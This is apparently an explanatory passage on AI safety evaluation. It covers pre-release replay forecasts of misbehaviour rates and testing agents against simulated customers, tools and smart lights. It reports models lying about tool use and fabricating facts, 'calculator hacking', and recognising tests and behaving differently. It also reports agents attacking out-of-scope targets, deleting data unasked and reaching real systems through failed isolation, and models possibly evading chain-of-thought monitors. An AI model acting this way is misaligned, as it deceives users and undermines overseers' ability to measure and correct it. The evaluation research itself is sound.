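This needs no importance weights for the new response, and it doesn't matter whether the old model would ever have written it.

The old model wrote the earlier responses in h. This hardly matters for the first message, which the user writes before any model has answered, but by the tenth message the conversation might have gone differently with the new model. Importance weights could correct for this in principle, but replay omits them because they would vary too much over thousands of words to be useful.

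It also stops after one response, so it never shows how the user reacts. Shadow running has the same weakness.

### How the study worked

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe OpenAI's procedure, which they call deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
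2. Let the new model write the next response, under conditions as close as possible to those of the live product.
3. Search the responses automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Fix the grading instructions for every kind of misbehaviour, old or new, and count how often each occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare.

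The team analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. The conversations came from the versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 that reason before answering. The sample left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

Another language model, GPT-5, graded the responses for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as harassment or unsafe help with self-harm. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool. One of these, calculator hacking, first appeared with GPT-5.1, which used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something.

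The main test was on GPT-5.4. The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then improved the replay software and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The forecasts for the earlier models are retrospective.

### Forecasting the direction of change

A developer first wants to know whether a misbehaviour is about to become more or less common. OpenAI usually judges this using a set of difficult prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. These prompts cover nine of the categories, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases.

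In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of the 13, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. In the other 14, where the rate changed less, replay was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times, which is about as good as chance.

The 12 to 7 result is good but based on little evidence, because the two methods differed in only five of the 13 cases. All five concerned either extremism or help with violent crime. None of the models failed on the difficult extremism prompts, so the prediction from them was no change in all three releases, which counts as wrong each time.

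### Forecasting the rate

Replay also estimates how often a behaviour will occur. Across 60 combinations of category and release, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a real rate of 10 would be 15 or 6.7.

The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because GPT-5.4's rates range from about 2 to more than 300 per 100,000 responses and common misbehaviours tend to stay common from one model to the next. The published rates for GPT-5.4 give a correlation of about 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for assuming that rates have not changed since GPT-5.2.

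The team had registered that assumption as the main alternative to replay, and replay did not outperform it overall. The table shows how the results changed as the team revised its forecasts and corrected its data.

| Version | Replay better than the old rate | p | Replay better than difficult prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts of 20 April | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
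| After corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

Williams and colleagues corrected two errors that had favoured replay. In one, somebody had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Because the team made the corrections after seeing the outcome, they do not count the final result against the difficult prompts as confirmation. On the old rate, the final p-value of 0.6567 gives no support to the claim that replay is better.

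A few categories decided this (rates per 100,000 responses):

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The scoring rule measures how surprising the real counts are under each forecast, and errors on common misbehaviours affect the score most. Replay's large gain on lying about tools and its large loss on fabricated facts almost cancelled out. Calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining difference. Replay predicted a rate of calculator hacking that was 21 times too low, and lower than GPT-5.2's, when the rate had tripled.

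Williams and colleagues point out that replay came closer than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 3 of the other 9. But this comparison is biased against the old rate, which by definition is wrong by at least that factor in all 11. An evaluator also cannot know before the release which categories will change that much. The first row of the table is a better argument for replay, because a developer who had assumed no change would have had no warning that lying about tools was about to triple.

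### Separating the two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the conversations have changed since the log, or because replay does not reproduce the conditions of the live product. To separate the two, the team also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after the release. With GPT-5.4 writing the responses throughout,

forecast/real rate = (rate on old conversations/rate on new conversations) × (rate on new conversations/real rate)

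The first factor measures the error from changes in the conversations, and the second measures the error from differences between replay and real use. Suppose the rates are 60 when replaying old conversations, 40 when replaying new ones and 100 in real use. The first factor is then 60/40 = 1.5 and the second is 40/100 = 0.4. These errors partly cancel, so the forecast of 60 is too low by a factor of 1.67.

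Differences between the replay environment and live use caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that generated responses differently from the live product, a problem they say they have since fixed.

This is encouraging, because engineers can fix software more readily than they can stop users' behaviour from changing. However, the result comes from one release, and the product changed little. The team also found that misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this. The team now thinks replaying only the most recent conversations might have worked better.

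An evaluator can measure infidelity before a release by replaying the current model on its own conversations, where the real rates are known. This is the same check as running an off-policy estimator on the old controller. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports this check on GPT-5.5. The median error was a factor of 1.5, and some of the error was too large to be due to chance.

### Replaying agents that use tools

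Replay is harder when the model acts as an agent, for example by editing files or sending requests to other computers. The files may have changed since the original conversation, and giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

The team solved this by having another language model make up the tools' replies. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulating model could consult the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool replies and read-only versions of network services. A judge, also a language model, then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. The judge chose wrongly in 11.6% of cases when the simulating model had none of these resources and in 49.5% when it had all of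 them, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

This judge could no longer tell simulated from real, though a better one might. The team had also spent eight rounds improving the simulator and the judge against each other. GPT-5.4, replayed with simulated tools, misbehaved about as often as it had in real use, and this result is more useful for forecasting.

### Public conversations for outside evaluators

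To test how well outsiders could forecast without OpenAI's private logs, the team replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 between older ChatGPT models and people who agreed to publication. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent private logs. The WildChat forecasts were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less in a given category.

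Outsiders also usually can't read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. When this was hidden from the grader, the average error for the dishonesty categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance. WildChat is therefore good enough to identify the most common problems, but often too imprecise to compare two similar models.

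### When the model can recognise a test

A language model can infer that it is probably being tested and respond accordingly, because its training text includes descriptions of tests and its input may look like one. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. According to OpenAI, it has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend. A controller that balances a pole, by contrast, receives only angles and speeds. It may act differently in a simulator because those numbers differ, but nothing in its inputs or training refers to being tested.

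Replay should make a model less likely to suspect that it is being tested, because the messages come from real users. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was a test, searched the chain of thought for statements that the model was being tested for alignment, and searched it for any reasoning about graders or oversight.

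| Source | Judged to be a test | Says it is being tested | Reasons about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly working against the developer) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking (cheating to get a high score) | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |

The judging copy mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Replayed conversations had no more of these signs than real ones, which is strong evidence that replay works for ordinary chat with this model.

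The later result for agents is less reassuring. When OpenAI replayed coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, the model's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original runs. Several other models produced the original runs, so the gap between 9.6% and 0.76% may be due more to the model than to the simulation. OpenAI also reports that reasoning about oversight was almost equally common in real and simulated use. It puts more trust in the judge, which misclassified simulated continuations as real in 42.6% of cases. But the judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, and a more capable model may detect flaws that it missed.

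A model that suspects it is being tested may behave well because it expects to be graded, or carelessly because it believes that nothing around it is real. The second possibility arose in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, where Astra attacked simulated targets outside its assignment and often considered in its reasoning that they might be simulated. Apollo Research, another outside tester, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it was allowed to reason. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way.

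The problem seems to be growing. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI as finding more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, than in GPT-6 Astra.

### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI has published forecasts of this kind for several models. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI estimated from GPT-5.2 conversations that 99.9534% of responses would comply with its harassment policy. That leaves about 47 violations per 100,000 responses. The study later measured 63, although the two samples may not be strictly comparable. The forecasts for GPT-5.5 could not be tested fairly, because OpenAI changed the replay software so much that later measurements were no longer comparable.

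Replaying internal coding tasks predicted that severe misbehaviour would be more frequent with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5. Severe misbehaviour means actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. When OpenAI monitored employees' use of the model, it saw increases of similar size. This is the best confirmation so far that replay can forecast the behaviour of agents, although some of the replayed tasks came from an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes forecasting easier.

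GPT-6 Astra then did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, receiving 34 flags for severe misbehaviour over the same 54,218 tasks, compared with Sol's 73. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. A more plausible explanation is that the monitor now detects less, because it relies on the chain of thought and, according to the same card, Astra's contains less incriminating information than its predecessor's. Some of the drop in flags may therefore come from misbehaviour that the monitor now misses.

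In its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, the independent evaluator METR (2026) wrote that it might worry more if later models appeared to misbehave much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection. Ruling that out would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### What replay leaves out

Replaying past conversations can't reliably detect very rare harms. OpenAI puts the detection limit in its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for this afterwards, as in the search for rare failures in simulators. That works only if the old conversations contain situations in which the new model could fail. For example, if the new model is the first that can make payments, the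 old conversations won't include requests for them.

The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has a similar limit. It would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out, but that is a single, fairly common example. The search found nothing new in real GPT-5.4 conversations. With 700,000 conversations, this rules out new kinds that occur more often than about once in 35,000 responses, if the search always finds any kind that appears at least ten times.

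Replaying one response at a time also misses effects that build up over a conversation. Suppose a new model is slightly more likely than the old one to agree with a user's delusion. In replay, its response follows a series of more cautious ones from the old model, whereas in real use it follows the new model's own earlier agreement, and the user may have become more convinced. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. That result may hold for ordinary chat but not for agents that take hundreds of steps, and OpenAI recommends that tests match the length of real runs.

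OpenAI developed the method, the models and the graders, and only it has the logs needed to check the forecasts. To its credit, the team registered its hypotheses in advance and published unfavourable results. But using the same grader before and after a release can hide an error. If the grader misses half of all lies, a forecast of 100 per 100,000 will match the measured rate even though the true rate is 200. An outside evaluator with access to the logs could test for this by having people grade a sample of the replayed and real responses, including some that the grader had passed.

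## Testing AI agents against simulated users, tools and devices

An AI agent may take fifty steps to finish a task, and what it sees at each step depends on its earlier actions. Replaying old conversations tests only one response at a time, so evaluators build an artificial environment in which other programs play the user, answer the agent's requests and decide whether it succeeded.

### An artificial customer-service desk

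τ-bench, a widely used test of this kind, imitates customer service at an airline and a shop. Each of its 165 tasks consists of a description of what the customer wants, a database of bookings or orders, and the company's rules. A run goes as follows:

1. A language model reads the description and writes the customer's first message.
2. The agent answers the customer or calls a tool, for example to look up an order or cancel a flight.
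3. If the agent called a tool, the tool reads or changes the database and returns a result. If it wrote a message, the simulated customer replies.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the conversation ends.
5. A program compares the final database with the correct one.

The program also searches the agent's messages for any facts the customer needed, as Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues explain in *Lost in Simulation* (2026). The customer, tools and database together make up the plant.

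An automatic judge can pass an agent that does nothing. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an audit in which do-nothing agents passed 38% of airline booking tasks, presumably because the correct outcome in those tasks was to leave the database unchanged. Evaluators should run a do-nothing agent first, since a score of 45% means little if that agent scores 38%.

The simulated tools must also have no route to real ones, and a test counts as offline only if someone has checked this. In 2026, developers disclosed that isolation had failed in some tests and that agents working on simulated tasks had reached real systems.

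### How far the comparison with robots holds

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, propose describing the faults of such tests in the terms that roboticists use. They trace the sim-to-real gap to four elements of the control loop:

| Element | Robot | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Noisy sensors, different cameras | Typos, rephrased requests, other languages |
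| Action | Imprecise or delayed motors | Several tools with the same name or similar functions |
| Transition | Wrong friction or mass | Timeouts, incomplete replies |
| Reward | A score that omits part of the aim | A score that ignores cost and delay |

Their paper sets out a research agenda and does not test the scheme. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measures the effects of faults in the same four elements. It adds 22 kinds of fault to 199 tasks, each a single request that needs a tool. Most of the faults are based on problems that software developers had reported. Across 21 models, observation faults lowered accuracy by less than 5%, transition faults by about 30% and reward faults by about 40%.

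The observation mapping holds, but the size of the effect depends on what changes. Changing the language of a request does far more damage than the typos and rewordings the benchmark used as observation faults. Liu and colleagues cite tests in which GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% with English requests to 28.5% with Chinese ones, and Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often understood the request and chose the right tool, but filled in a value in Chinese where the software expected English.

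The transition mapping also holds, since a failed tool call is an unexpected response from the plant. The benchmark replaces the result of the first tool call with an error message and checks what the agent does next. Every run includes this error, so the 30% loss applies only to tasks in which an error occurs. Errors are more likely in tasks that need more calls. If each call has a 2% chance of failing, an agent that makes one call per task encounters an error in 2% of its tasks, while one that makes 50 calls encounters at least one in 64%.

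The benchmark gives full credit for retrying with the correct tool. A retry is harmless in the test because the first call never ran. But a real payment can go through even if its confirmation times out, so an agent that retries may pay twice.

The other two mappings, for action and reward, are weaker. A robot has an action gap when its motor does not do exactly what the policy commanded. A duplicate tool makes it harder for the agent to choose the right tool, but does not change the command the agent gives. The benchmark's reward faults are misleading descriptions and response times in the list of tools, which the agent reads as ordinary text. The 40% loss therefore shows that misleading text can misdirect agents, but not whether the test's score reflects what users want.

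One remedy from robotics, domain randomisation, does carry over to AI agents. Zhou and colleagues trained a small model on requests and tool lists with added faults. Compared with a model trained by the same method on clean tasks, it closed about 27% of the transition gap, although its training contained no failed calls.

Each of these tasks is a single request, so the benchmark leaves out the customer's replies. In a longer conversation, the replies are part of the transition, just as the tools' results are, and the replies are harder to simulate.

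### Simulated customers compared with people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in τ-bench. Each of the 165 tasks had three human conversations, all with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The team then ran the same tasks with 31 language models as the customer.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with human customers. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models as simulated customers, reaching up to 77.8%. These simulated customers were easier to serve because they gave complete information early and seldom objected when something went wrong. The table compares people with GPT-4o, one of the models that simulated customers.

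| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggest a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one return, the person typed only a name and postcode when the agent asked for identification, and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o answered the same question in full sentences and finished in three turns. Four models trained to imitate people gave lower success rates than real people did, which the researchers think is because the models had trouble following the task description.

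Telling a simulator to behave more like a person may not help. On 50 tasks, the team instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did, and its success rates moved further from the human ones.

Seshadri and colleagues asked how much the choice of simulator matters. They kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's 115 shop tasks and changed only the model that played the customer:

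| Simulated customer | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% |

A developer who changed the simulator between tests could therefore see an improvement of almost 9 percentage points even if the agent had not changed.

The comparison with people used 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. The levels were based on how many times the agent passed each task in five runs with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, from none at the hardest level to all five at the easiest. The simulated success rate was therefore 50% by design, compared with 45.2% with American participants.

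The small overall difference hides larger errors in both directions. On the tasks that the agent had always failed with a simulated customer, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On those where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded with only 39.0%. The study summarises such errors as

calibration error = Σᵢ wᵢ·|human success rate at level i − simulated success rate at level i|

where wᵢ is the share of human conversations at level i. For the American participants it was 15.1 percentage points.

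The result for the hardest tasks may partly reflect how the researchers chose them. A task with a true success rate of 20% has about a one-in-three chance of failing five runs in a row, and would then look impossible. This selection effect cannot explain the shortfall on the moderately difficult tasks, although each difficulty level contains only three tasks.

Zhou and colleagues used a similar measure but graded difficulty by the average over all their simulators, which reduces this problem. The error between different groups of people was 8.1 points. It was 9.6 for GPT-4o and 22.0 for the worst simulator in their main results. A simulator can therefore write very differently from a person and still predict success rates fairly well.

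An average over all users also hides which groups the agent serves worse. In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, the agent succeeded with 50.6% of the Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of those who spoke African American Vernacular English. The calibration error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second.

The failures also had different causes. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of those with simulated customers, compared with 24.5% of those with people. With people, the customer was usually at fault, for example through a misunderstanding. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would spend too little effort on helping confused customers. But some of the failures with people may come from the role-play, because the participants were acting from a written description and real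 customers are less likely to misunderstand what they want.

Both studies kept the agent fixed in their human trials, so they show that simulated success rates can be wrong, but not whether simulated customers would rank several agents incorrectly. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing agents widely in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check the ranking.

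### When the judge and the customer disagree

The people in the τ-bench study also rated each conversation. They considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the automatic judge had failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it had passed.

The judge may still be right in some of these cases, because the agent may have solved the problem in a way that the task's designer had not foreseen. In others, a customer may leave satisfied because the agent promised a refund that it never entered in the database, and only the automatic check would detect this. The two measures capture different things, so an evaluator should report both.

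A simulated customer's ratings are a poor substitute for ratings from people. GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations much more favourably than people did, especially on how human the agent seemed, but was slightly stricter about whether the task was complete.

### Planting faults in the simulator

*SimEval-IR* (Zerhoudi, 2026) found that how human a simulator seems is a poor guide to choosing simulated users for testing search engines. A common check trains a classifier to tell simulated users from real ones and rates a simulator highly if the classifier fails. Over 48 comparisons, this rating had a correlation of only 0.09 with how well the simulator ranked search systems. A simple comparison of how far down the results users clicked did better, with an absolute correlation of 0.43.

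Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested three existing sets of checks for user simulators by planting ten faults in a simulator. The faults included giving the simulated user the wrong goal, making it accept broken work and making it favour one agent. The sets detected six, five and six of the faults. None detected the favouritism, although it changed the agents' scores and ranks. Simulators that accepted broken work even received higher combined scores from the checks than undamaged ones.

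The team's own checks detected all ten faults, but this is limited evidence that they work because the team also chose the faults. The checks assess how a simulator ranks agents, how its users behave as a group, and how faithfully each simulated user represents a particular person. None of the six simulators tested on 351 real sessions was best on all three measures, and the simulator that ranked agents most accurately did not behave the most like real users.

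### Smart lights under a camera

Agents can also control physical devices, so a simulator's results can be compared with real measurements. In *SimVerity*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) made this comparison using ordinary smart lights in an occupied home. A script switched a light on or off, waited a set time (only 0.05 seconds in some trials), and checked the result. The team ran the same trials in SimuHome, a smart-home simulator. They monitored the real lights with a camera and counted its evidence only if the camera had first been shown to distinguish on from off.

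The simulator passed all 240 trials. In the real home, the result depended on what the check asked:

| Check | Failures in 240 real trials |
|---|---|
| Had the system reported the command complete? | 240 |
| Did the software report the right state? | 20 |
| Did the camera see the right state? | 42 |
| Was the light in the right state after it had settled? | 0 |

All 42 failures that the camera recorded came from switching a light off and checking it within a quarter of a second, while it was still visibly on. The simulator predicted the final state of each light correctly but got the timing wrong. This hardly matters for a lamp, but it would matter for an agent that looks at the room right after each command and bases its next action on what it sees.

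The 17.5% failure rate depends on the waiting times the team chose, so it does not predict the rate in other homes. When the team repeated the audit in an office and a second home, it found no failures in the software's reports or in the settled states. The relays there report a new state only after the device has confirmed it. The cameras at those sites could not capture timing to a fraction of a second, so the team recorded no verdict for checks that needed that precision instead of counting them as passes.

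Delays can also be much longer. After someone switched on a television by other means, the software kept reporting the old state for at least about 160 seconds in the two cases the team could time properly.

Zhan and colleagues then tried to predict which passes would fail in reality. For each kind of check, action and chain of devices, they estimated the risk as

r = (k + ½)/(n + 1)

where n is the number of earlier trials that had passed in simulation and k the number of those that failed in the home. With 42 failures in 240 trials, r is about 0.18. They fixed these estimates in advance and tested them on a new arrangement, in which a door sensor switched a lamp. Here the first verdict came from the home's real software running with virtual devices.

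In all eleven test sessions, the estimates predicted failures better than a baseline that ignored the kind of check. But six of the last eight sessions produced identical results, so those eight count for much less than eight independent successes. A simpler table of each device's usual delays did better than the estimates in seven of those eight, when curtains kept the light steady.

The pattern also appeared when a language-model agent chose the commands. The simulator passed all 32 of the agent's trials, but the camera recorded 12 failures. Some other agents were harder to audit because they did not always carry out the planned scenario. For one custom-built agent, only 52% to 88% of runs matched the plan, and the rest could not be compared. Switching that agent to a different model and provider raised the share to 100%.

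### What agreement between simulators is worth

The team also replayed 160 of the light trials in a second simulator, S5-HES. It runs in steps of 0.1 seconds, so it could not evaluate the camera check in the 40 trials with a wait of 0.05 seconds. The other 120 trials all passed in both S5-HES and SimuHome, including 21 that had failed in front of the camera.

Requiring both simulators to approve a trial lowered the failure rate among approved trials from 18.75% to 17.5%, but only because it excluded the 40 shortest waits. In the remaining trials, the second simulator approved all 21 failures and all 99 successes, so its approval gave no information about which trials would fail.

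Agreement between proxies is therefore evidence only if they could have disagreed. Two simulators that both treat a light as switching off instantly will agree however slowly real lights fade, just as retrained copies of a robot policy would have agreed about the flipped drawer. Likewise, if five language models all play a polite customer who has every detail ready, an agent's good score with all five is little evidence of how it would handle an impatient one. Caban makes the same point about judges, which can agree perfectly about a conversation even when the simulated customer is unrealistic.

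An evaluator can check what a second simulator would add by testing it on cases that the first is known to have gotten wrong. If the second makes the same mistakes, a few real trials would be a better use of the budget than a third simulator.

### What a control engineer would miss

A pole-balancing controller has four known state variables. An AI agent's state includes what the user wants, how every tool works internally and whether each online service is running. Most of this is hidden from the agent, and a software update can add to it at any time, so engineers cannot divide the state into boxes and check them one by one.

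Stability has no agreed meaning for AI agents. Defining it requires an equilibrium and a way to measure distance from it. A completed task could serve as the equilibrium, but there is no accepted way to measure how far a half-finished conversation is from completion, or to tell whether the last message brought it closer. Evaluators can still measure narrower behaviors, such as whether an agent recovers from a failed tool call or keeps repeating it.

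People also adapt to the agent, whereas gravity stays the same whichever controller engineers install. If a customer-service agent gives in after the third complaint, customers will learn to complain three times. The new agent causes this change, so the change cannot appear in earlier logs or in a simulator fitted to them.

Finally, the same action can be harmless or harmful depending on the context. Emailing a bank statement is helpful if the recipient is the user's accountant but a breach of privacy if the recipient is a stranger with a similar name, although the two tool calls look alike. A barrier certificate needs a description of every unsafe state. For a reactor, that description can include a numerical temperature limit, but nobody can write a complete description for a general-purpose assistant.

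### Narrow agents with few tools

These objections lose much of their force when an agent has a narrow job. Suppose it can only look up orders and issue refunds. For each order, let

B = total refunded − amount paid

B starts at or below zero. A small program between the agent and the payment system can reject any refund that would make B positive. If the program handles requests one at a time, B never exceeds zero, whatever the agent or the customer writes. This makes B a barrier certificate, and no model of the language model's behaviour is needed. The guarantee holds only if the agent has no other way to give money away, such as a tool for issuing vouchers.

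With so few tools, an evaluator can also test every listed fault. *AgentRobustBench* has six kinds of failed tool call, so an agent with five tools has 30 combinations of tool and fault. If the agent completed 300 runs of each combination without a failure, or 9,000 runs in total, the evaluator could put the failure rate for each combination below about 1%. Fixed rules can score these runs, as they do in the benchmark, so the result does not depend on another language model's judgement.

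That bound still holds only for the simulated customers in the test. The limit on refunds also does not stop the agent from refusing a refund that is due, or from falsely telling a customer that the money is on its way. To make claims about these failures, the evaluator needs conversations with people. Giving the agent an email account or a web browser brings back the wider problem that much of the harm it could do would not show up in any number a program can check.
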